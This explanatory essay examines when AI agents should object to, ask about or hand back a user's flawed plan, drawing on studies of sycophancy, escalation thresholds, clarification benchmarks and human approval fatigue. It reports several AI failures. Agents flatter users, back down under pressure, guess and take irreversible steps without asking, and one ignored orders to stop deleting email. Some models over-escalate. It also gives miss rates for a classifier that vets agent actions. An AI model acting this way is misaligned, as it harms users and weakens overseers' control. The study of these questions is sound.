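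The researchers then wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters without fact-checking tools also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. A flaw that an experienced manager has missed is probably hard for a rater to spot too. If developers train on users' approvals, a careless approval rewards the bad plan.

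It is less clear whether this training makes models more sycophantic. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two forms decreased when Sharma and colleagues used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

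Newer evidence further weakens the simple version of the theory. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) checked three collections of human preferences. In Anthropic's, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

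Even a weak average preference for agreement could make a model more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 possible replies agree with a mistaken user, including five of the ten that score highest. Training the model to write more like those ten pushes its rate of agreement from 30% towards 50%, even if the other replies that agree score badly.

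Removing flattering examples from the data may not prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model learned sycophancy from pairs of model-written answers, even though the chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often (5.93%) than the rejected ones (6.41%).

What an agent knows about its user also affects whether it objects. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. They tested single replies rather than agents at work, but the notes an agent keeps on its manager are much like such a profile.

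### Rewards for finished tasks

Developers also train agents on tasks whose results software can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) surveyed nine benchmarks for coding agents and found that all nine score only the result, and none measures whether an agent was right to decline a task.

A training reward that works the same way encourages guessing. Suppose an instruction is unclear and the agent has a 20% chance of guessing what the user meant. A correct result earns one point, and a question earns nothing because it leaves the task unfinished. Guessing then earns 0.2 points on average, so training will favour it however useful the question would have been. A flawed plan makes this worse, because whoever writes the test usually works from the plan. An agent rewarded for refunding every order that meets the manager's rule would get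 full marks for refunding the pre-orders and lose marks for holding those refunds back.

Madiraju and Madiraju also ran Gemini 3.5 Flash in four harnesses. On tasks with unclear instructions, it mostly guessed in three of them, scoring 0.2 out of 1 for seeking clarification in each. In the fourth, Agent-Skills, it scored 0.4. The researchers' own harness came first on their overall measure, which rewards planning, but was one of the three that scored 0.2. This small exploratory study can't show that training rewards caused the guessing. But the model was the same throughout, so the higher score with Agent-Skills must come from the software around the model or from chance.

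### Backing down under pressure

Some agents object and then back down. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested whether the repeated feedback and revision typical of agents' work encourages this. Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews, half of them invented, was genuine. They did this four times: with no follow-up, after being asked "Are you sure?", after a user told them they were wrong, and after listing reasons for and against their own answer.

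The models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when the user only asked whether they were sure, and 15.5% to 34% when the user contradicted them. Contradiction reduced accuracy in all six models, by 6.3 percentage points on average, from 60.4% to 54.2%. Listing reasons reduced accuracy to 56.9%, even when the user didn't argue.

The user disputed every answer, including the wrong ones, and so was right to object about 40% of the time, although Jittham calls the contradiction false pressure. Models that gave in at random, as often as these did, would have lost about five points of accuracy. Most of the reported 6.3-point loss could therefore come from how often the models gave in, without any special tendency to abandon correct answers. The study reports such a tendency, with models dropping a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and correcting a wrong one in 6.1%, but those figures imply a loss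 of about 13 points, which doesn't match the reported loss.

The main measure of sycophancy, the share of reviews that a model called genuine, is also doubtful. That share rose from about 60% to 71% when the user contradicted the model. But the user argued that a review was fake whenever the model called it genuine, so a higher share doesn't necessarily mean more agreement with the user. The models had no tools, so these results may not carry over to an agent that can settle the argument by opening an order or running a test.

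A model that backs down may simply be unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models multiple-choice questions, repeating each one up to 100 times to see how much the answers varied. They measured the variation as entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the share of runs in which the model chose answer *a*. *H* is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its choices evenly between two. The researchers then suggested a new answer, always a wrong one, and recorded how often the models switched to it:

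| Questions | Switched when the answer never varied (*H* = 0) | Switched when it varied (*H* > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The effect was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on the economics questions, where it switched 7.0% of the time when certain and 77.2% when uncertain. But uncertainty explains only part of the problem. The models switched on 31.3% of all diagnosis questions, and leaving out the uncertain ones lowers that rate by just over two points.

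Guo and colleagues attribute the switching at *H* = 0 to sycophancy that the models learned in training. But they didn't compare the models before and after that training, and a model can give the same answer 100 times without good grounds for it. Models also generally switched more often when the suggestion came from an expert, such as the attending physician. A manager's order probably has some of the same authority.

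The two causes, sycophancy and uncertainty, need different remedies. If the refund agent has worked out that the pre-orders arrived on time but refunds them anyway, more information about the orders won't help. Its developer has to change what training rewards, or how the agent handles disagreement. If the agent can't tell whether a delivery in June was late, it needs the release date or someone to ask. Training it to stick to its judgement would only make it defend its guesses, and the manager would get more objections to her good plans as well as her bad ones. Guo and colleagues likewise recommend addressing sycophancy in the training that shapes a model's behaviour, and uncertainty through better training data and model design.

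### Instructions not to ask

Some guides for developers have advised against letting an agent stop to ask when it is unsure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, released with the model in August 2025, includes text for developers to copy into an agent's instructions. It reads in part, "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". Under these instructions, the agent should instead choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it afterwards. A clerk who worked this way would pay all 1,000 refunds and then leave a note about the pre-orders.

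OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* lists "overly deferential" among the model's faults. It explains that "we often want the model to go off and 'just do things'" and recommends the same block of instructions. OpenAI's *gpt 5 for coding cheatsheet* repeats the instruction not to ask a person to confirm assumptions.

OpenAI offered this wording to developers who wanted more independent agents, not as a general rule. The prompting guide also says that an agent should ask sooner when it uses a payment tool than when it runs a search. On that advice, the refund agent should be quick to ask, but a developer who copies only this wording tells it the opposite.

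The advice had softened by 2026. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* still encourages the model to proceed with the work, but tells it to ask when missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. The guide also tells developers to avoid words like "never" for matters of judgement, such as when to ask for clarification.

Even the newer advice might not save the shop's money, because the manager's rule looks complete. Another sample prompt in the guide, for customer service, defines success partly as "any allowed action is completed before responding". An agent that followed it would pay before mentioning any doubts. All of this comes from one company, and the guides don't show how many developers use the wording.

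### What customers want

OpenAI had some evidence that customers dislike interruptions. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, tested GPT-5 before its release and found that the model sometimes stopped to ask for clarification, which "created unnecessary friction" in longer tasks. Cursor told the agent that it "should almost never ask the user whether to proceed with a plan". It also shortened the model's messages because the status updates disrupted users' work.

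Carrying out a plan without discussing it first made sense for Cursor, which shows the agent's edits as proposals that the user can reject. Trying a plan and throwing it away may well take less of the user's time than discussing it. That reasoning doesn't apply to refunds, because a shop can't reject a refund after the customer has received it.

There is a broader case for agents that do as they are told. The manager answers for the result and may know things that the agent doesn't. She may mean to refund the pre-orders as a goodwill gesture, and an agent that held them back would be replacing her decision with its own guess. Obedient software is also easier to predict. Where bad plans are rare, most objections will be false alarms. If 1% of a firm's 1,000 daily jobs are bad and its agents object to 10% of the good ones, its staff will deal with 99 needless objections a day to catch at most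 ten real problems.

These are good reasons to leave the decision to the manager and not to bother her about trivial or reversible jobs, but much weaker reasons to withhold what the agent has found. The agent could tell her before paying that 300 of the orders are pre-orders, and then do whatever she says. She would probably rather read one sentence than risk $15,000.

But she may never have made that choice. The developer who sets up the agent decides how readily it asks questions, and hears from users who find them annoying.

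## Getting agents to object, ask or hand back the decision

Users also complain about agents that don't ask. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user hadn't expected. Using a language model to sort the posts, they found 6,623 such cases. In 276 of them, the agent took a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking first, and in 81 it asked for permission when it should have carried on.

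These counts can't show which problem is more common, because people post about what annoys them. Across 23 kinds of failure, the number of Reddit complaints about each was unrelated to how many people had experienced it in a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users. Between 14 and 17 respondents also rated how serious each kind was. They rated needless questions among the mildest, at 1.93 on a five-point scale, and acting without asking as more serious than average and harder to notice. Users see a needless question because it stops the work until they answer, but they may never find out that the agent failed to ask one.

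### Four responses to a doubtful plan

Suppose the refund agent has noticed the pre-orders. It can mention them and keep paying refunds. The manager can then check the agent's reason for concern, but she may not have time to act on it, because the agent may finish the list before she opens the message. Raising a concern while continuing to work is most useful when she can undo the work, as when an agent edits a document.

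The agent can also ask whether she meant to include pre-orders, and hold those 300 refunds until she replies. That gives her the reason and the time to act on it, while the agent can still pay the other 700 customers. She can answer in one word, but the question covers only what the agent thought to ask about.

Sometimes an agent has doubts but doesn't know what to ask. It may see that the refunds total far more than the shop has ever paid in a month, but not know why. It can then escalate, which means handing the decision back to the manager. She gets a warning and time to think, but may have to find the fault herself.

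The agent can also refuse. This protects the money just as well as escalation does, but it takes the decision away from the manager. If she wants to refund the pre-orders, she has to overrule the agent or refund the customers herself.

### When to hand back a decision

An agent that handed back every decision would save nobody any work, so it needs a rule. Let *e* be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong decision, and *R* the cost of a person's time to review it. If the agent acts, the expected cost is *e* × *C*. If it hands the decision back, the cost is *R*. So it should hand back when

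*e* × *C* > *R*, or equivalently *e* > *R* / *C*.

If a mistake costs $500 and a review costs $20, the threshold is a 20/500, or 4%, chance of error. At a 3% chance, acting without a review costs $15 on average, which is less than the price of the review. At 10%, it costs $50 on average, so a review saves $30.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the agent judges its own chance of error correctly, and that the cost rises as its judgement gets worse. An agent that gets 10% of some kind of job wrong but estimates 3% will hand none of these jobs back. Over 100 jobs, its mistakes will cost about $5,000, while reviewing them all would have cost $2,000. An underconfident agent also wastes money. If it is wrong 1% of the time but estimates 6%, it spends $20 of the manager's time on each job to avoid an average loss of $5.

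The refund order raises another difficulty. If *e* is the chance that the agent misapplies the manager's rule, it is close to zero, because the agent can be certain that a pre-order meets the rule. For *e* to be useful here, it has to be the chance that the manager would reject the result. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define a mistake this way, as a decision that differs from the person's own preference. Even with this definition, an agent that has noticed nothing odd about the pre-orders will put *e* near zero and pay.

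It also matters whether the agent weighs each refund separately or the whole list together. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the manager didn't mean to include pre-orders. A mistaken refund costs $50 on average, so the expected loss on each is $15, which is less than the $20 it would cost to ask. An agent that decides one refund at a time will pay all 300 without asking. But a single $20 question would settle the whole list, on which the expected loss is 30% of $15,000, or $4,500.

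### How readily models hand back decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict real human decisions that were already on record: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate more highly. They gave each model a case and a statistical hint, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. The researchers compared hints of different reliability to estimate how accurate a model's predictions had to be before it acted on at least half of them.

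This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. In the Qwen family, the larger model was more cautious, at 81% against 56% for the smaller one. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had thresholds above 100%, so the researchers estimate that they would hand back most cases even if they were certain to be right.

The models didn't know the costs in this part of the study, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a threshold of 53% suits a business in which a mistake costs about twice as much as a review, and 91% suits one in which it costs about 11 times as much. If a mistake costs $500 and a review costs $20, the ratio is 25, and a manager who installed GPT-5-mini without checking its threshold would get an agent that acts far too readily.

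The researchers then removed the hints and used each model's choices to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. On average they were right 75% to 80% of the time, while their implied estimates ranged from 76% to 97%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78% only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments.

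Instructions helped to some extent, much as a general warning reduced some models' losses in XYEval. The researchers told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as handing the case back, which puts the threshold at 75% accuracy. They also let the models reason for longer. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the cheaper choice:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
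|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B further on worked examples was even more effective. The examples used the accuracy given in the hint to work out the chance of error, then multiplied that chance by the loss an error would cause. The model then chose the option with the lower expected loss almost every time, even on the film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training.

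That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the hint supplied the probability and the model only had to multiply. When the researchers removed the hint, the trained model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The model had learned the rule but couldn't estimate the probability it needed to apply it. The refund agent would have to make that estimate itself, because nobody will tell it how likely its manager is to be wrong.

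### Noticing what to ask about

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that they need to ask. Specialists hid or muddled three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, half of them software tasks and half database queries. One query is for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database, with no definition of "quick". Another is for schools in northern California but names southern ones.

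Agents usually find these gaps, which the researchers call blockers, only after starting work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the written request. The agents can question a simulated colleague, a language model with a list of the gaps. It supplies the missing information if a question targets a gap, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

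The main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of an agent's questions that target a gap, and recall, *R*, is the share of gaps that it asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

This formula, the harmonic mean, stays low if either measure is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%.

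The results for four models follow. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model and tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
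| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps. Gemini asked between six and seven, most of them irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks. But in eight of the failed runs that the researchers examined, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it instead of asking.

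Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.5 asked questions about 53% of the gaps and solved 29% of the tasks, compared with 25% and 9% for the older GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 improved less, solving 27% of the tasks compared with 24% for its predecessor.

The large drops in the table partly reflect how Trinh and colleagues built the test. They kept only tasks that agents almost never solved by guessing, and an agent had to close every gap to succeed. An agent that finds each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, will find all four in about 14% of attempts, and will do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. The 36% figure is close to the 39.3% of database tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved. In ordinary work a sensible guess is often right, so failing to ask would usually do less harm.

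The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a new gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end it gained up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, asking a question therefore raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of targeting a new gap.

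The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, in both the kind of work it had trained on and the other kind. But each of these tests used only 30 tasks. The training also needs a complete list of what is missing, which exists only because the researchers hid the information themselves. Asking about missing information is also easier than questioning a complete order. An agent that needs to count quick pit stops can't write its query properly until it knows what "quick" means, whereas an agent with the refund list can finish without asking the manager anything.

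### Deciding while the work is under way

An agent often learns more as it works, so it may want to reconsider whether to ask at every step. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the mathematics for a small language model that can hand its work to a stronger one. The small model keeps a running estimate, *B*, of its chance of getting the answer right and revises it by Bayes' rule as it writes. In the simplest version of the rule it hands over when

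*B* < *q* − *g*/*L* + *k*/*L*,

where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right, *g* the cost of handing over, *L* the cost of a wrong answer, and *k* the cost of finishing the work itself.

If the helper is always right and finishing costs nothing, this becomes *B* < 1 − *g*/*L*. With a $20 review and a $500 mistake, the agent hands over when its chance of being right is below 96%, as before. If the manager decides correctly only 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 91%, so the agent should carry on unless its chance of error exceeds 9%.

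This simple rule does not account for the fact that one more step might resolve the uncertainty, so Shaikh also calculates the best threshold for each step, working backwards from the last. In a simulation of 40,000 questions, that threshold stayed between 2% and 8% for most of the work, then jumped to 75% at the end. The small model should therefore keep going unless it has almost no chance of success, and ask for help at the end if it is still unsure.

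That schedule suits a model writing an answer, because nothing happens until it finishes. A refund agent spends money at every step, so waiting costs much more. The agent should be most cautious before the first payment.

In the simulation, the small model answered 60% of questions correctly and the stronger one 90%. With the best thresholds, the small model handed 40% of the questions to the stronger one, and the pair got 96.0% right. With the simple rule, it handed over 68%, and the pair got 93.4% right. Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from a result above 90%, since it comes from assuming that the stronger model does equally well on easy and hard questions.

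In another simulation, Shaikh made the small model overconfident by giving some of the questions it would get wrong the same signals as those it would get right. When 30% of its failures had these signals, the small model asked for help in 37% of cases instead of 47%, and overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

The only test on real models was much narrower. It used 257 short programming tasks and two models from the Qwen family, which solved 62.3% and 80.9% of them alone. The small model handed over whenever its estimated chance of success fell below 50%. It did so on 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Letting the small model finish every task before deciding gave about the same result but took over 40% more generated text. (The comparison counts text from either model as equally expensive, which flatters any method that relies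 on the larger one.)

This test used a constant threshold, so Shaikh's step-by-step schedule hasn't yet been tested on real models. The running estimate was also fairly weak. It was barely better than chance at the start, and by the end it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 76% of the time. The test also used a larger model instead of people. Unlike a person, a larger model won't get tired or annoyed, but it may share the smaller one's weaknesses, and here it failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller model got wrong.

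### What developers tell their models to do

The companies that build these models also publish rules on how the models should disagree. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the models use its principles in training to criticise and revise their own answers. According to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either do its best on a task or make clear where it is holding back. If it declines, it should say so, as a "transparent conscientious objector", but it doesn't have to give its reasons. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, the constitution lets Claude voice its concerns, but Claude should then try to fix it the user's way.

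OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes as its formal framework for how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. The February 2025 version allowed the assistant to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests, while respecting the user's final decision. The rules listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* include "Don't be sycophantic", "Highlight possible misalignments" and one on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions. OpenAI has since revised the document, including in October 2025.

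On these points the two companies want much the same thing, a model that speaks up and then lets the user decide. OpenAI's rule on misalignments is the closest to the refund case because it covers requests that conflict with what the user is trying to achieve. But OpenAI classes that rule and the one on clarifying questions as guidelines, which developers can override most easily. A developer could override both by telling an agent never to hand work back. Anthropic lets its model decline without giving reasons, which could leave a manager knowing that something is wrong but not what, although an agent with no need for discretion would presumably explain itself.

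Both documents set out intentions, and behaviour can fall short of them, as it did for models from both companies in the false-accusation tests.

### Refusing, and overruling a refusal

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) criticises most AI systems built to work with people for following instructions even when this is counterproductive or unsafe. The paper proposes that AI systems use "intelligent disobedience", as guide dogs do when they learn to ignore a command to walk if a car is coming. In *Bad AI, Good AI* (2025), a conference talk, Mirsky challenges researchers to build a guide robot that can do the same. The robot would have to reason about what others are trying to do and choose when to interrupt.

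The guide dog's case is unusually clear because the dog can see the car, its owner can't, and the owner certainly doesn't want to be run over. The refund agent can also see orders that the manager hasn't looked at, but it can't be nearly as sure what she wants, so it has good reason to ask her rather than simply refuse.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, accept that machines should sometimes refuse, but argue that they must give reasons and that people must be able to have "the last word" in at least some situations. Machines can refuse by mistake, and someone must be able to overrule them for the mistake to be corrected. In their scheme, the user proves their authority and accepts liability for the consequences. For example, a passenger rushing to hospital could force a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn.

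In this scheme, whether users can overrule a refusal depends on the reason for it. They can overrule a refusal that protects only themselves, or one based on law or ethics. They can overrule one based on efficiency or damage to the machine only in an emergency. They can't overrule a refusal that protects other people from physical danger, because those people haven't agreed to the risk.

Slavkovik and colleagues say in one passage that a blind owner shouldn't be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car, but their summary lets users overrule refusals made for their own safety. In another of their examples, a robot refuses on ethical grounds to send phishing emails. Their rules would let the user force it to send them, although the recipients haven't agreed to this. It would be more consistent to let users overrule only refusals meant to protect the users themselves or their property.

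By that standard, the refund manager should clearly make the final decision, since refunding the pre-orders risks only the shop's money. If the agent has told her that 300 of the orders are pre-orders and she still wants to refund them, she is doing so deliberately, and her overruling the agent isn't a failure of the system.

### The price of an objection

Suppose a clerk risks his standing by objecting, so he objects only when he thinks his manager is probably wrong. If his judgement is sound, more than half of his objections will be justified, and the manager will have good reason to read the next one carefully.

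An agent that follows the escalation rule with a 4% threshold will hand back decisions even when an error is unlikely. Suppose it hands back 100 decisions with an average chance of error of 10%. Reviewing them costs $2,000 and prevents about ten mistakes that would have cost $5,000 in total, so the agent is right to ask. But the manager will find nothing wrong with about 90 of them and may well start approving them without reading, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue. Even a perfectly calibrated agent should raise more of these false alarms when reviews are cheaper relative to mistakes.

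The agent could help the supervisor by attaching to each warning an estimate of how likely a problem is, along with the reason. She can then skim a warning marked "5%, unusual address" and stop at one marked "90%, the game wasn't out yet". The percentages are useful for this only if they are reliable, and most of the models in *Act or Escalate?* were overconfident. If the percentages are unreliable, she can still judge the warning by the reason given.

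Developers can also penalize asking, as Trinh and colleagues did with a 0.1-point penalty in training. A manager could similarly limit her agent to five questions a day, so that it has to choose the most important. But a limit can suppress good objections as well as bad ones, as fear does among employees. On a day with seven bad plans, she would hear about at most five.

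## Reviewing the plan before it runs

A supervisor can tell the agent to write down its plan and wait for someone to review it, rather than rely on the agent to notice a bad plan. If the reviewer approves the plan, the agent starts work, and if not, it writes a new one. This would give the manager of the online shop the same time to think as a clerk's question would have, but someone would still have to notice the pre-orders.

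*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this sequence with 248 people, who used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Users who took part in planning and execution could fix imperfect plans and correct mistakes along the way, but they did not get better at telling when to trust the result, possibly because a wrong plan can look plausible. In some tasks, their involvement made the plan worse.

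### What a reviewer needs to see

For the refund task, the agent might propose to find every order that arrived more than two days late, calculate and pay the refunds, email each customer an apology and report the total. The manager would probably approve this plan because it restates her own instruction. The flaw is in how the shop's system calculates due dates, which the plan doesn't cover.

The plan would be more useful if the agent also stated its assumptions, for example that it counts the delivery time from the day of payment. Anyone who remembers that the shop sells games before their release could then see the mistake. But the agent can list only the assumptions it can identify, and a busy reader may skim over the one that matters.

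Actual orders are harder to misread. Pre-orders make up 30% of the list, so ten orders picked at random would include at least one about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If pre-orders made up only 1%, ten random orders would include one less than 10% of the time. So the agent should also show the most extreme cases, such as the ten longest delays. All ten would probably be about three months late, which is longer than couriers usually take.

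The agent can also do a trial run, in which it works through the whole list without paying anybody and reports what it would have paid, broken down by product. The manager would then see $15,000 going to people who bought games that weren't out yet. If a full trial isn't possible, the agent could pay the first ten customers and wait.

Many approval requests show none of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looks at 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. It attributes 80 cases to users who had let the agent approve everything automatically and 31 to requests that gave the user too little information, with some overlap. These requests showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run. The reports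 cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often review works.

### Approval points and tired reviewers

An approval point is a step at which an agent must wait for a person's consent. There may be one for the whole plan or one for every command. Software has to enforce the wait, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

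The weaknesses of human approval were known long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate work because they think people are unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person gets out of practice, yet has to step in when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal. Research on vigilance had also found that even highly motivated people can't watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge noted that making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

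A manager reviewing a refund plan has more time than a nuclear reactor operator and could spend an hour on it. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software practitioner's blog, Friedrichsen accepts this difference but expects companies to want reviewers who work nearly as fast as their agents. He describes plans of 50 to 100 lines or more, written with complete confidence and usually correct, but with an occasional serious mistake past line 123. He calls this probably the "worst UI possible" for someone whose job is to catch rare errors. He offers no measurements, but the problem is familiar from long software licences, which people often accept without reading.

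Loss of practice may matter more for the refund order than loss of attention. The clerk knows about pre-orders because he opens orders all day. If agents handle the refunds for five years, the shop may no longer employ anyone who would think of pre-orders, even when reading the plan carefully.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because software practitioners in the study said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry.

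Reviewers may also skip checks for sensible reasons of their own. Suppose that 5% of plans are flawed, and that a careful reading takes 20 minutes and catches 80% of the flaws. If a flawed plan that slips through costs the reviewer four hours of trouble, a careful reading saves him

0.05 × 0.80 × 240 = 9.6 minutes

on average, so he is better off not bothering. If the same plan costs his employer 40 hours, each reading saves the employer 96 minutes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a fuller mathematical model of this conflict. In their model, workers who are neither biased nor tired may hand work to an AI and stop checking it, and a small difference in how well someone spots errors can tip them from checking to not checking at all. If they are right, rest breaks alone won't produce careful reviews.

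Asking people less often doesn't necessarily help either. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action and another left the decisions to a model. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

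The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the people who set them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then mostly said yes when the agent asked. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. With four rules each, the group must have had 35 members, so about 60% of its 245 unrequested actions went ahead, compared with roughly 40% in the other group. Fatigue can't easily explain the difference, because the people who set rules had fewer requests to answer. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected, but the groups differed in several ways and the study can't separate the effects of those differences.

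### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

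The decline fits approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had little to lose by agreeing, because the project wasn't their own. Even so, missing six out of seven clearly dangerous commands is a poor result for people who knew someone was evaluating them.

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a model that decides whether to block each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the comparison itself. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

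The classifier doesn't check harmless steps such as reading a file, or edits inside the user's project. For everything else, it reads the user's messages and the commands that the agent wants to run. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might talk it into a bad decision. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about what the first one flagged. Anthropic reports how each stage performed:

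| Test | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 invented attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

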